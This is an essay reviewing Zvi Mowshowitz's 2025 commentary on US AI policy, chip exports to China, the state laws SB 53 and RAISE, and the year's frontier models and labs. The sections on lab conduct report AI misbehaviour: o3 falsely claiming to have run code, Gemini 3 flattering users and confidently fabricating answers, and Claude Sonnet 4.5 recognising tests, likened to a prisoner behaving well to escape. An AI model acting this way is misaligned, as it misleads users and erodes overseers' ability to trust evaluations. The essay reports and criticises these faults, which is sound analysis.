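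He also thought the administration was failing by its own standard. He could understand a government that did whatever it took to beat China, and the early permitting reforms had made him think this might be one. Instead it was alienating allies, restricting immigration, blocking wind and solar power on federal land and threatening tariffs on AI processors. By February, the administration was doing badly on several of his November tests.

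Others also saw Paris as a turning point. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, criticised the event for replacing caution with boosterism and found deep fractures in international AI governance. MacCarthy (2025) welcomed the change in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, though he thought the press had paid too much attention to the supposed victory of innovation over regulation.

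### Gulf chip sales and the state-law moratorium

Mowshowitz wrote in December 2025 that the administration had at first acted "generally wisely" on chip exports, including on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. He was looking back, and may have remembered the early policy more kindly because of what followed.

By the same account, the policy changed in May as David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI, gained influence. Sacks argued for large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Mowshowitz rejected his reasoning but thought a case could be made for the sales with good enough safeguards. He took a similar position at the time, writing in *AI #123* in July that the Emirates deal could turn out well, but that as far as he knew the key details were still not public.

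Congress was meanwhile considering a moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. It would have stopped states from regulating AI but created no federal rules, the kind of preemption Mowshowitz had opposed in November. The Senate removed it at the start of July by 99 votes to 1. Mowshowitz agreed with Daniel Eth, an AI policy commentator, that many senators had switched sides once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, and that party leaders then aimed for a unanimous vote to hide the real division. In December he still thought the moratorium had come dangerously close to passing.

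Supporters of the moratorium often said that states were considering more than 1,000 AI bills. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found that about 40% of these were not really about AI. Of the rest, about 90% imposed no specific requirements on AI developers, which leaves around 60. Adler would be surprised if more than 40 a year mattered for the most advanced AI, and about 80% of state bills never become law, which leaves about eight a year. Mowshowitz accepted the estimate but noted that eight laws a year could still add up, and that even one could matter a great deal.

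He also warned the industry against celebrating a lack of rules. He argued that companies that refused a debate over regulation in 2025 would like the debate in 2026 or 2027 less, and the one after a major disaster least of all.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July. Vance's description of it in Paris and the attempted moratorium had given Mowshowitz reason to expect a bad plan, and he later wrote that he had been "very worried this would be net destructive". In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, he judged it net helpful and found it hard to imagine the people in charge approving a much better one. He thanked Ball, who had helped write the plan.

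The plan is a list of recommended actions for federal agencies, grouped under innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Mowshowitz paid most attention to the proposals on safety and security:

| Area | What the White House proposed | Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Test the most advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers | Excellent, but he wanted to know how officials would get access before release and what they would do if they found a danger |
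| Interpretability | Fund research into how AI systems work inside, how to control them and how to make them robust | Pleasantly surprised to see it at all |
| Biosecurity | Require federally funded laboratories to use proper screening, and help DNA suppliers share data on suspicious customers | Very helpful, though far from sufficient against what he considered the biggest practical near-term danger |
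| Export enforcement | Explore checking the location of advanced chips, work with intelligence agencies against smuggling, and close gaps in controls on chipmaking equipment | A pleasant surprise, given the administration's willingness to sell H20s to China |

The proposals on evaluations gave a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. The institute's survival in some form was one of the better results among Mowshowitz's November tests. He also praised a proposal to guarantee the military access to computing power in a national emergency.

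Most of Mowshowitz's criticism was about what the plan left out. The White House wanted more electricity for data centres but omitted solar and wind. It wanted skilled workers but not skilled immigrants, and it called for new research while cutting science funding elsewhere. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, but Mowshowitz believed the White House was trying to prepare for AGI without admitting it.

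One of his two worries about the plan was a rule that the government should buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". He feared that officials would impose their own idea of neutrality, as he thought the Biden administration had done. The executive order that put the rule into practice mostly reassured him, because it applied only to federal purchases and vendors could meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it. He expected no change in what agencies bought, unless officials stretched the order's separate truthfulness requirement to cover political disputes.

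The other worry was pressure on state laws. Agencies would consider a state's "regulatory climate" when awarding AI funding, although the White House promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". Mowshowitz would have welcomed this pressure on rules that obstruct data centres or on badly designed discrimination laws. But at the launch event, Trump called for a single federal standard and said that one state could not be allowed to hold up the industry. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the president still wanted a moratorium. Democrats in Congress raised both worries, which he considered reasonable, though he thought the danger came mainly from elsewhere in the administration.

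### The dispute over the plan's rhetoric

The White House opened the plan by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI, and promised that winning it would bring "a new golden age of human flourishing". Mowshowitz disliked this language but focused on the proposals. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum that also carries Mowshowitz's posts, objected strongly there.

Habryka called the plan close to the worst piece of policy work he had seen. He argued that rhetoric is what matters in a document of this kind, because the plan has almost no legal force and most of its proposals are vague. He said officials would interpret the proposals in the spirit of the opening paragraphs, and could easily drop any that conflict with it and add others that fit. He compared the plan's admirers to opponents of nuclear war who applaud a huge expansion of the arsenal because the same document funds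 iodine tablets.

Habryka reviewed the plan heading by heading and approved of some items, including research on controlling AI and preparation for AI incidents, but he thought the bad items mattered far more. He especially opposed building more chip factories in America, because the small number of places that can make advanced chips gives governments their best means of enforcing a future agreement to slow down. Mowshowitz had wanted a much bigger push for such factories. He was judging the plan by whether it helped in a race he thought was already under way, whereas Habryka was judging it by whether it made the race easier to stop, so their disagreement has little to do with rhetoric.

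Mowshowitz replied that the rhetoric was terrible but did not make international agreement any less likely. Habryka answered that people do not normally call a plan good when they mean it is less destructive than they had feared. After the two had talked, Mowshowitz conceded that he should have emphasized more strongly how terrible he found both the rhetoric and the administration's overall direction. He said he would address this in future posts, probably the weekly roundup.

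Another reader urged him not to. The reader argued that plenty of people already comment on whether Trump is good or bad, while few can explain what a plan tells federal agencies to do and how they could do it well. The reader added that partisan criticism would reduce Mowshowitz's influence with officials and would not change an election. The reader has a point about where his posts are most useful, but Habryka's argument was about how officials would carry out the plan, which someone who studies implementation can't ignore. Mowshowitz could have stayed neutral between the parties and still said plainly that the proposals might not survive.

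### The argument over chips

Mowshowitz's case for export controls starts from computing power, which companies need both to train AI models and to run them for users. He considered America's vastly greater access to it the country's biggest advantage over China, and gave export controls much of the credit. He cited DeepSeek as an example, writing in July that it had coped very well with a severe shortage of chips for training but would not have nearly enough to run its next model as widely as it wanted.

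He then assumed that the world's supply of top chips would stay roughly the same whoever bought them, so each side's share of them is what matters. Suppose Nvidia makes 100 units of computing power a year and China makes 5 of its own. If the United States and its allies keep all of Nvidia's output, they have 20 times as much as China. If Nvidia sells 20 units to China, the totals are 80 and 25, and the ratio falls to about 3 to 1. Nvidia makes 95% of the chips in both cases, so a policy that aims only at market share would not account for this change.

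Mowshowitz cared more about who uses chips than about who makes them. In early July a House committee on China proposed barring Chinese-made hardware from advanced data centres that use American technology. He liked most of the committee's recommendations, and was glad they did not mention "market share", but he saw no point in the hardware ban. An American model running on a Chinese chip would use up some of China's scarce chip supply, whereas an American chip in China adds to it.

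Sacks and Nvidia wanted more chip exports. The White House argued in its Action Plan that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It proposed helping companies export complete packages of American chips, models and applications. According to Mowshowitz, Sacks defined beating China by Nvidia's share of chip sales. He warned that if America refused to sell, China would supply other countries with its own chips and build a rival "AI tech stack" on them.

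The argument for selling AI chips to China is stronger than Mowshowitz usually acknowledged. Customers who build their systems around one company's hardware may stay with it for years, and a guaranteed home market could help Huawei, China's leading chip designer, improve. But the argument depends on how soon Chinese companies could make enough good chips to replace American ones. Mowshowitz wrote in December that the case for sales seemed to rest partly on a forecast of Huawei's output that was at least ten times too high. If he was right, the sales gave up a large advantage to prevent competition that was still far off. If Huawei expanded much faster, export controls would be less valuable. He also thought the idea of exporting a "full stack" was confused, since foreign customers can already use American models that run on chips located elsewhere.

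### From the H20 to the H200

By the time of the Action Plan, the administration had reversed its position and was willing to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. In August it agreed to allow sales of the H20 and some AMD chips in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. Mowshowitz opened *AI #129* (2025) by quoting the constitutional ban on taxing exports, and accused the government of selling out national security. Neither opponents nor supporters of the exports can easily justify the payment, because it does not make the chips less useful to China, and if exports strengthen America's position, the government has no reason to tax them.

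Mowshowitz described the next two decisions in his December look back. He wrote that in October, Sacks and Nvidia came remarkably close to winning approval for the B30A, a much more powerful chip from Nvidia's newest generation. He thought approval would have brought China close to parity in chips and called it "completely insane". He credited unnamed key people with stopping it.

In December the administration approved sales to China of the H200, which is older than the B30A but considerably better than the H20. Mowshowitz thought this had substantially eroded America's lead, and that China was only pretending to be reluctant to buy the chips. He also suspected that the muted reaction to GPT-5 had made officials less worried about what China might do with the chips.

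The H200 decision supports Habryka's warning that officials could drop the better parts of the plan, since the administration promised in July to enforce chip controls more strictly and relaxed them five months later. However, no one could have predicted the decision from the administration's rhetoric. Beating China might mean keeping the best chips at home, while building the largest AI ecosystem might mean selling as many as possible.

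### The December order and the remaining hopes

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order intended to limit state regulation of AI, and told reporters that AI companies needed a central source of approval. Tech Policy Press' *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) is an interview about the order with Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham University law professor who had argued that it would fail in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the order was weaker than the moratorium. But it confirmed the second of Mowshowitz's worries about the Action Plan, and his judgement that the main threat to state laws came from outside the plan.

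At the end of the year he described the White House, under Sacks's influence, as an active force against efforts to survive advanced AI, and later even against efforts to beat China. He placed most of his remaining hopes elsewhere. He had seen what he called modest success in California and New York. The defeat of the B30A sale showed that some people in Washington could still block the decisions he feared most, and he thought Congress had asked good questions at a hearing on AI that summer. In July he had passed on a story from Nate Soares of MIRI about an elected official who said over dinner that they feared that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and that the process could begin within three years. Mowshowitz concluded that officials could handle more of the truth than people usually told them.

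## Which labs and state laws mattered by December 2025

Mowshowitz reviewed nearly every major model released in 2025 and usually advised readers which one to use for which task. His own favourite changed several times, but it always came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. He based this choice on usefulness and judged the models' safety and the companies' conduct separately. He was often harsh about a model he was using every day.

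### The best model to use

In March he favoured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* (state of the art), he recommended it for reasoning and raw intelligence, Claude for conversation and easier coding, and GPT-4o for images. Users' reports impressed him as much as the benchmarks, because many users said Gemini was the first model to manage a task they had tried on all the others. The release also made him less inclined to think that progress was stalling, a view that Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and the cost of running o3 had made more plausible.

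He switched to OpenAI's o3 in April because of its tools. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, he called it only modestly more intelligent than its predecessors. But it could search the web, run code and make images while reasoning, and it was good at deciding when to do so. He no longer had to consider whether a question was likely to waste his time. When mistakes mattered, he planned to have Gemini or Claude check its work.

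In May he called Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "probably the best model available" for anyone who didn't care about price or speed. The benchmarks in *Claude 4 You* gave this mixed support. On Aider's coding test, for example, Opus 4 came fifth, behind o3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's position had weakened, because an update had reportedly made Gemini worse at almost everything except coding.

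The same post called the competition a "three horse race", a view Mowshowitz developed in September. He wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had distinct strengths and that each had had the best model at some point. He was answering David Sacks, who had claimed that the leading models were about equally good and that customers would become locked in to one company's system. Mowshowitz replied that he had changed his main model several times that year, and that GPT-5, Claude and Gemini typically ran on three different kinds of chip, which users barely noticed. This weakens the lock-in argument for exporting American chips, at least for customers who only use the models.

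Mowshowitz placed three other companies behind the leaders:

- **DeepSeek** made excellent models, but he put it about eight months behind. In May he still thought it more likely than xAI to become a true fourth competitor.
- **xAI** had looked as if it might catch up in February, when it released Grok 3. By March he used Grok only to find immediate reactions on Twitter, and in late November he had not tried the new Grok 4.1.
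- **Meta** released Llama 4 in April, which he called a "total dud", and produced no leading model afterwards despite offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. He was glad it was struggling, because he found its vision for AI dystopian.

His case against xAI is the weakest of these. An Artificial Analysis index he cited in September gave Grok 4 a 65 and Anthropic's newest model a 63. He distrusted Grok's benchmark results and relied more on users' reports, but he had little recent experience of his own with Grok.

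That newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which became his usual choice at the end of September. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Is a Very Good Model*, he preferred it for coding, agents and conversation, and kept GPT-5 for the hardest bugs and for questions that needed long thought. Sonnet 4.5 was also faster in one comparison he cited, finishing in 39 minutes while GPT-5 took nearly two hours, though it cost $14 to run and GPT-5 cost $6.

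In November, Gemini 3 Pro and then Claude Opus 4.5 took first place within a week. Mowshowitz joked in *AI #144* that his assessment of Gemini as the new state of the art had lasted "about five hours", evidently counting from his own review. He still recommended Gemini for raw intelligence, creative writing and learning established subjects, but chose Opus 4.5 for most other work because it coded better, was pleasant to work with and wrote answers worth reading in full. Anthropic had also cut the price of Opus by two-thirds.

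Gemini outperformed Opus 4.5 on some measures. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, Opus scored 30.8% without web search, while Gemini scored 37.5%. In *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ranked Gemini first and Opus second on its indexes of text and vision ability. Mowshowitz's preference for Opus therefore reflects what the models were like to work with more than which could answer the hardest questions.

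OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the model outperformed industry professionals on GDPval, a test of professional work. Mowshowitz found it slow and thought the headline benchmarks exaggerated the improvement. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, he recommended it mainly for tasks that needed a lot of raw thinking, and told programmers to compare it with Opus 4.5. Opus was his main model at the end of the year.

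His preference lasted into 2026. In *Claude Codes #3*, he wrote that people had taken a month to realise that Anthropic, not Google, was "crushing everyone". He later used Opus 4.7 for coding and other interesting work, and GPT-5.4 for web searches and fact-checking.

### How the leading labs behaved

Mowshowitz's reviews show that he expected the labs to test models properly before release, publish the results, and train models that tell the truth. He did not rank the labs by their importance for safety.

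In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Mowshowitz considered the best model at the time, without the safety documentation that OpenAI and Anthropic normally provided. He blamed incompetence rather than concealment. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought the omission set a bad precedent but was not yet dangerous. Mowshowitz answered that nobody outside Google could know that. Thomas Woodside, another commentator, pointed out that Anthropic had measured a 2.1-fold improvement on its tests of help with biological tasks, against a limit of 2.8, and that a stronger Google model might already exceed a similar limit.

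Google published a safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research, harmful manipulation and, in a more exploratory way, misalignment. Google found that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, and repeats this in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. Mowshowitz agreed that the model posed no frontier safety problem. But in *Gemini 3: Model Card and Safety Framework Report*, he complained that Google made key information hard to find, and called the model "seriously misaligned in many ways". The two assessments are compatible because Google's thresholds concern how much harm a model could help cause, and Mowshowitz was objecting to how it behaved in ordinary use.

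Mowshowitz thought Gemini 3 pursued whatever resembled its training goals, even when the user wanted something else. It flattered people, shaped answers to fit a story and made things up. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it answered 53% of questions correctly, well above the previous best. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining, compared with 51% for GPT-5.1 and 48% for Sonnet 4.5. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 41% of all the questions.

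Mowshowitz also quoted Alice Blair, a newsletter writer who found that Gemini often refused to believe it was November 2025 and treated her articles as fiction. Blair suspected that Google had trained it too heavily on tests, so it mistook ordinary requests for tests. Mowshowitz discussed this explanation in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. It is speculative, but others found related faults. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked models to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. The latest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

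OpenAI had a similar problem in April with o3. Mowshowitz was using the model for most of his queries when he wrote *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. The research group Transluce had tested an early version that had no access to coding tools, and found 71 conversations in which it claimed to have run code on its own laptop. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for publishing its safety results on time and working with outside testers, but thought it had given the testers too little time. OpenAI had also revised its safety framework two days before the release. He did not believe it had done so to let o3 pass, but noted that he would have no way of knowing if it had.

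Mowshowitz criticized OpenAI most strongly for its conversion to a for-profit company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its for-profit arm capped investors' returns and owed anything above the caps to the nonprofit. He objected that the conversion would deprive the nonprofit of wealth and control that belonged to it. OpenAI said in May that the nonprofit would remain in charge. He considered the plan as it then stood one of the biggest thefts in history.

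OpenAI completed the change in October and called it a recapitalisation. It said the nonprofit still controlled the business and now held a stake of about 26%, worth some $130 billion. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated the final terms and secured commitments that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety and security decisions, and that a safety committee under the nonprofit could stop a release.

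Mowshowitz thought these concessions were highly meaningful for both money and control. He still called the outcome arguably the second-largest theft in history, after the Russian oligarchs' in the 1990s, and compared OpenAI to a mugger who demands all your money and settles for half. How much the nonprofit lost depends on how well OpenAI does, because the old caps mattered only if profits became enormous. In that case, they could have brought the nonprofit far more than a quarter of the company.

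Mowshowitz praised Anthropic most warmly. He considered Opus 4.5 both the most capable model and the "most aligned." His earlier evidence for ranking Anthropic's models highly on alignment came largely from the company's own tests, but CAIS also ranked Opus 4.5 first for safety.

Mowshowitz had two main criticisms of Anthropic. In September he wrote that the company was now clearly willing to push the public frontier of AI forward, including in areas that help with AI research, whatever it might have implied in the past. He also asked whether a responsible developer should release its tools for building agents so freely. His second criticism concerned Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised when it was being tested. The newsletter article *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5* compares this to a prisoner who behaves well for a chance to escape. Anthropic argued that its evidence of safety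 still held. Mowshowitz thought the model probably was better aligned than its predecessor, but was less confident that the problem was under control.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a safety report with each new frontier model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn of grave dangers. Since the law took effect in January 2026, a company risks a fine if it releases a frontier model with no safety documentation, as Google did in March 2025.

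New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, by 119 votes to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol before releasing a frontier model, publish a redacted copy and review the protocol every year. Developers had to explain in the protocol how they would test the model and "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. It also had to involve either weapons of mass destruction or an AI that, with no meaningful human involvement, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

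Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB the RAISE Act* that month. He strongly supported it, though he thought it insufficient on its own. He expected it to cost companies very little, since most affected companies already published similar plans and would mainly have to add the tests they intended to run. A report of a safety incident could be two sentences long. He admitted that a company could write a protocol that included no tests, and would get into trouble only if the public or the attorney general objected. The fines were also small compared with the harms, with a maximum of $30 million for a repeated violation, or 3% of the $1 billion in damage that counted as critical.

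A commenter also pointed out that the main definition of a frontier model required both 10^26 computing operations and a training cost above $100 million, so powerful models could fall below the cost threshold as computing became cheaper.

The Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the bill, called it an "eviction notice" for New York's 9,000 AI startups. Mowshowitz replied that none of them would have to do anything, which follows from the $100 million threshold. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, called the bill well-intentioned but said it would squander the state's lead in AI. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, argued that models were the wrong point of control for dangers such as biological weapons. That argument is reasonable for weapons that need physical materials, but it does not apply to crimes an AI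 could commit entirely by computer.

Critics at the Reason Foundation objected that the bill gave too much power to the executive branch. Mowshowitz doesn't fully answer this objection in his analysis. He liked the bill's flexibility, but a vague standard such as "appropriately" lets the attorney general decide much of what the law means.

The industry also spent money to oppose the bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against RAISE and other New York bills.

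As CAIS explained in *AISN #57*, a New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" to a bill before signing it. Mowshowitz had asked OpenAI's o3-pro for a forecast in June, and it gave a 65% chance that RAISE would become law unchanged and 15% that it would do so with amendments. The less likely outcome happened. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after obtaining changes that brought it close to California's law:

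| | SB 53 | RAISE as passed in June | RAISE as agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
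| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes | No |

The changes cut the maximum fines by 90% and removed the only direct limit on what companies could release. They also moved the start date from 90 days after signing, as Baker McKenzie had described it in June, to January 2027. Mowshowitz still counted the result as a success, though in "somewhat weakened form". Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, thought the similarity of the two laws mattered more than their remaining differences. The similarity also weakened the industry's complaint that companies would face different rules in every state.

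### The order of importance at the end of the year

Mowshowitz does not explicitly rank state transparency laws, export controls and preemption in his year-end posts. The most natural reading puts export controls first, preemption second and the state laws third.

He used his most extreme language about chip sales to China, which he thought were giving away America's main advantage. He was calmer about the December order against state laws, writing in *AI #147* that it might lead to court cases or "may amount to little". He mildly praised the results in California and New York.

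Preemption matters more than the two existing laws because it could remove both and prevent stronger ones. That matters a great deal to Mowshowitz, who thought RAISE was insufficient even before Hochul weakened it. In December he also wrote that the administration was still offering "nothing" in the way of federal rules to replace the state laws.

This order is an inference from the strength of his language, and it partly reflects which decisions were in the news. The order also depends on the goal. Export controls affect how much computing power Chinese companies have, but they don't make OpenAI, Google or Anthropic test their models more carefully. SB 53 and RAISE were the most important measures he discussed for that purpose.
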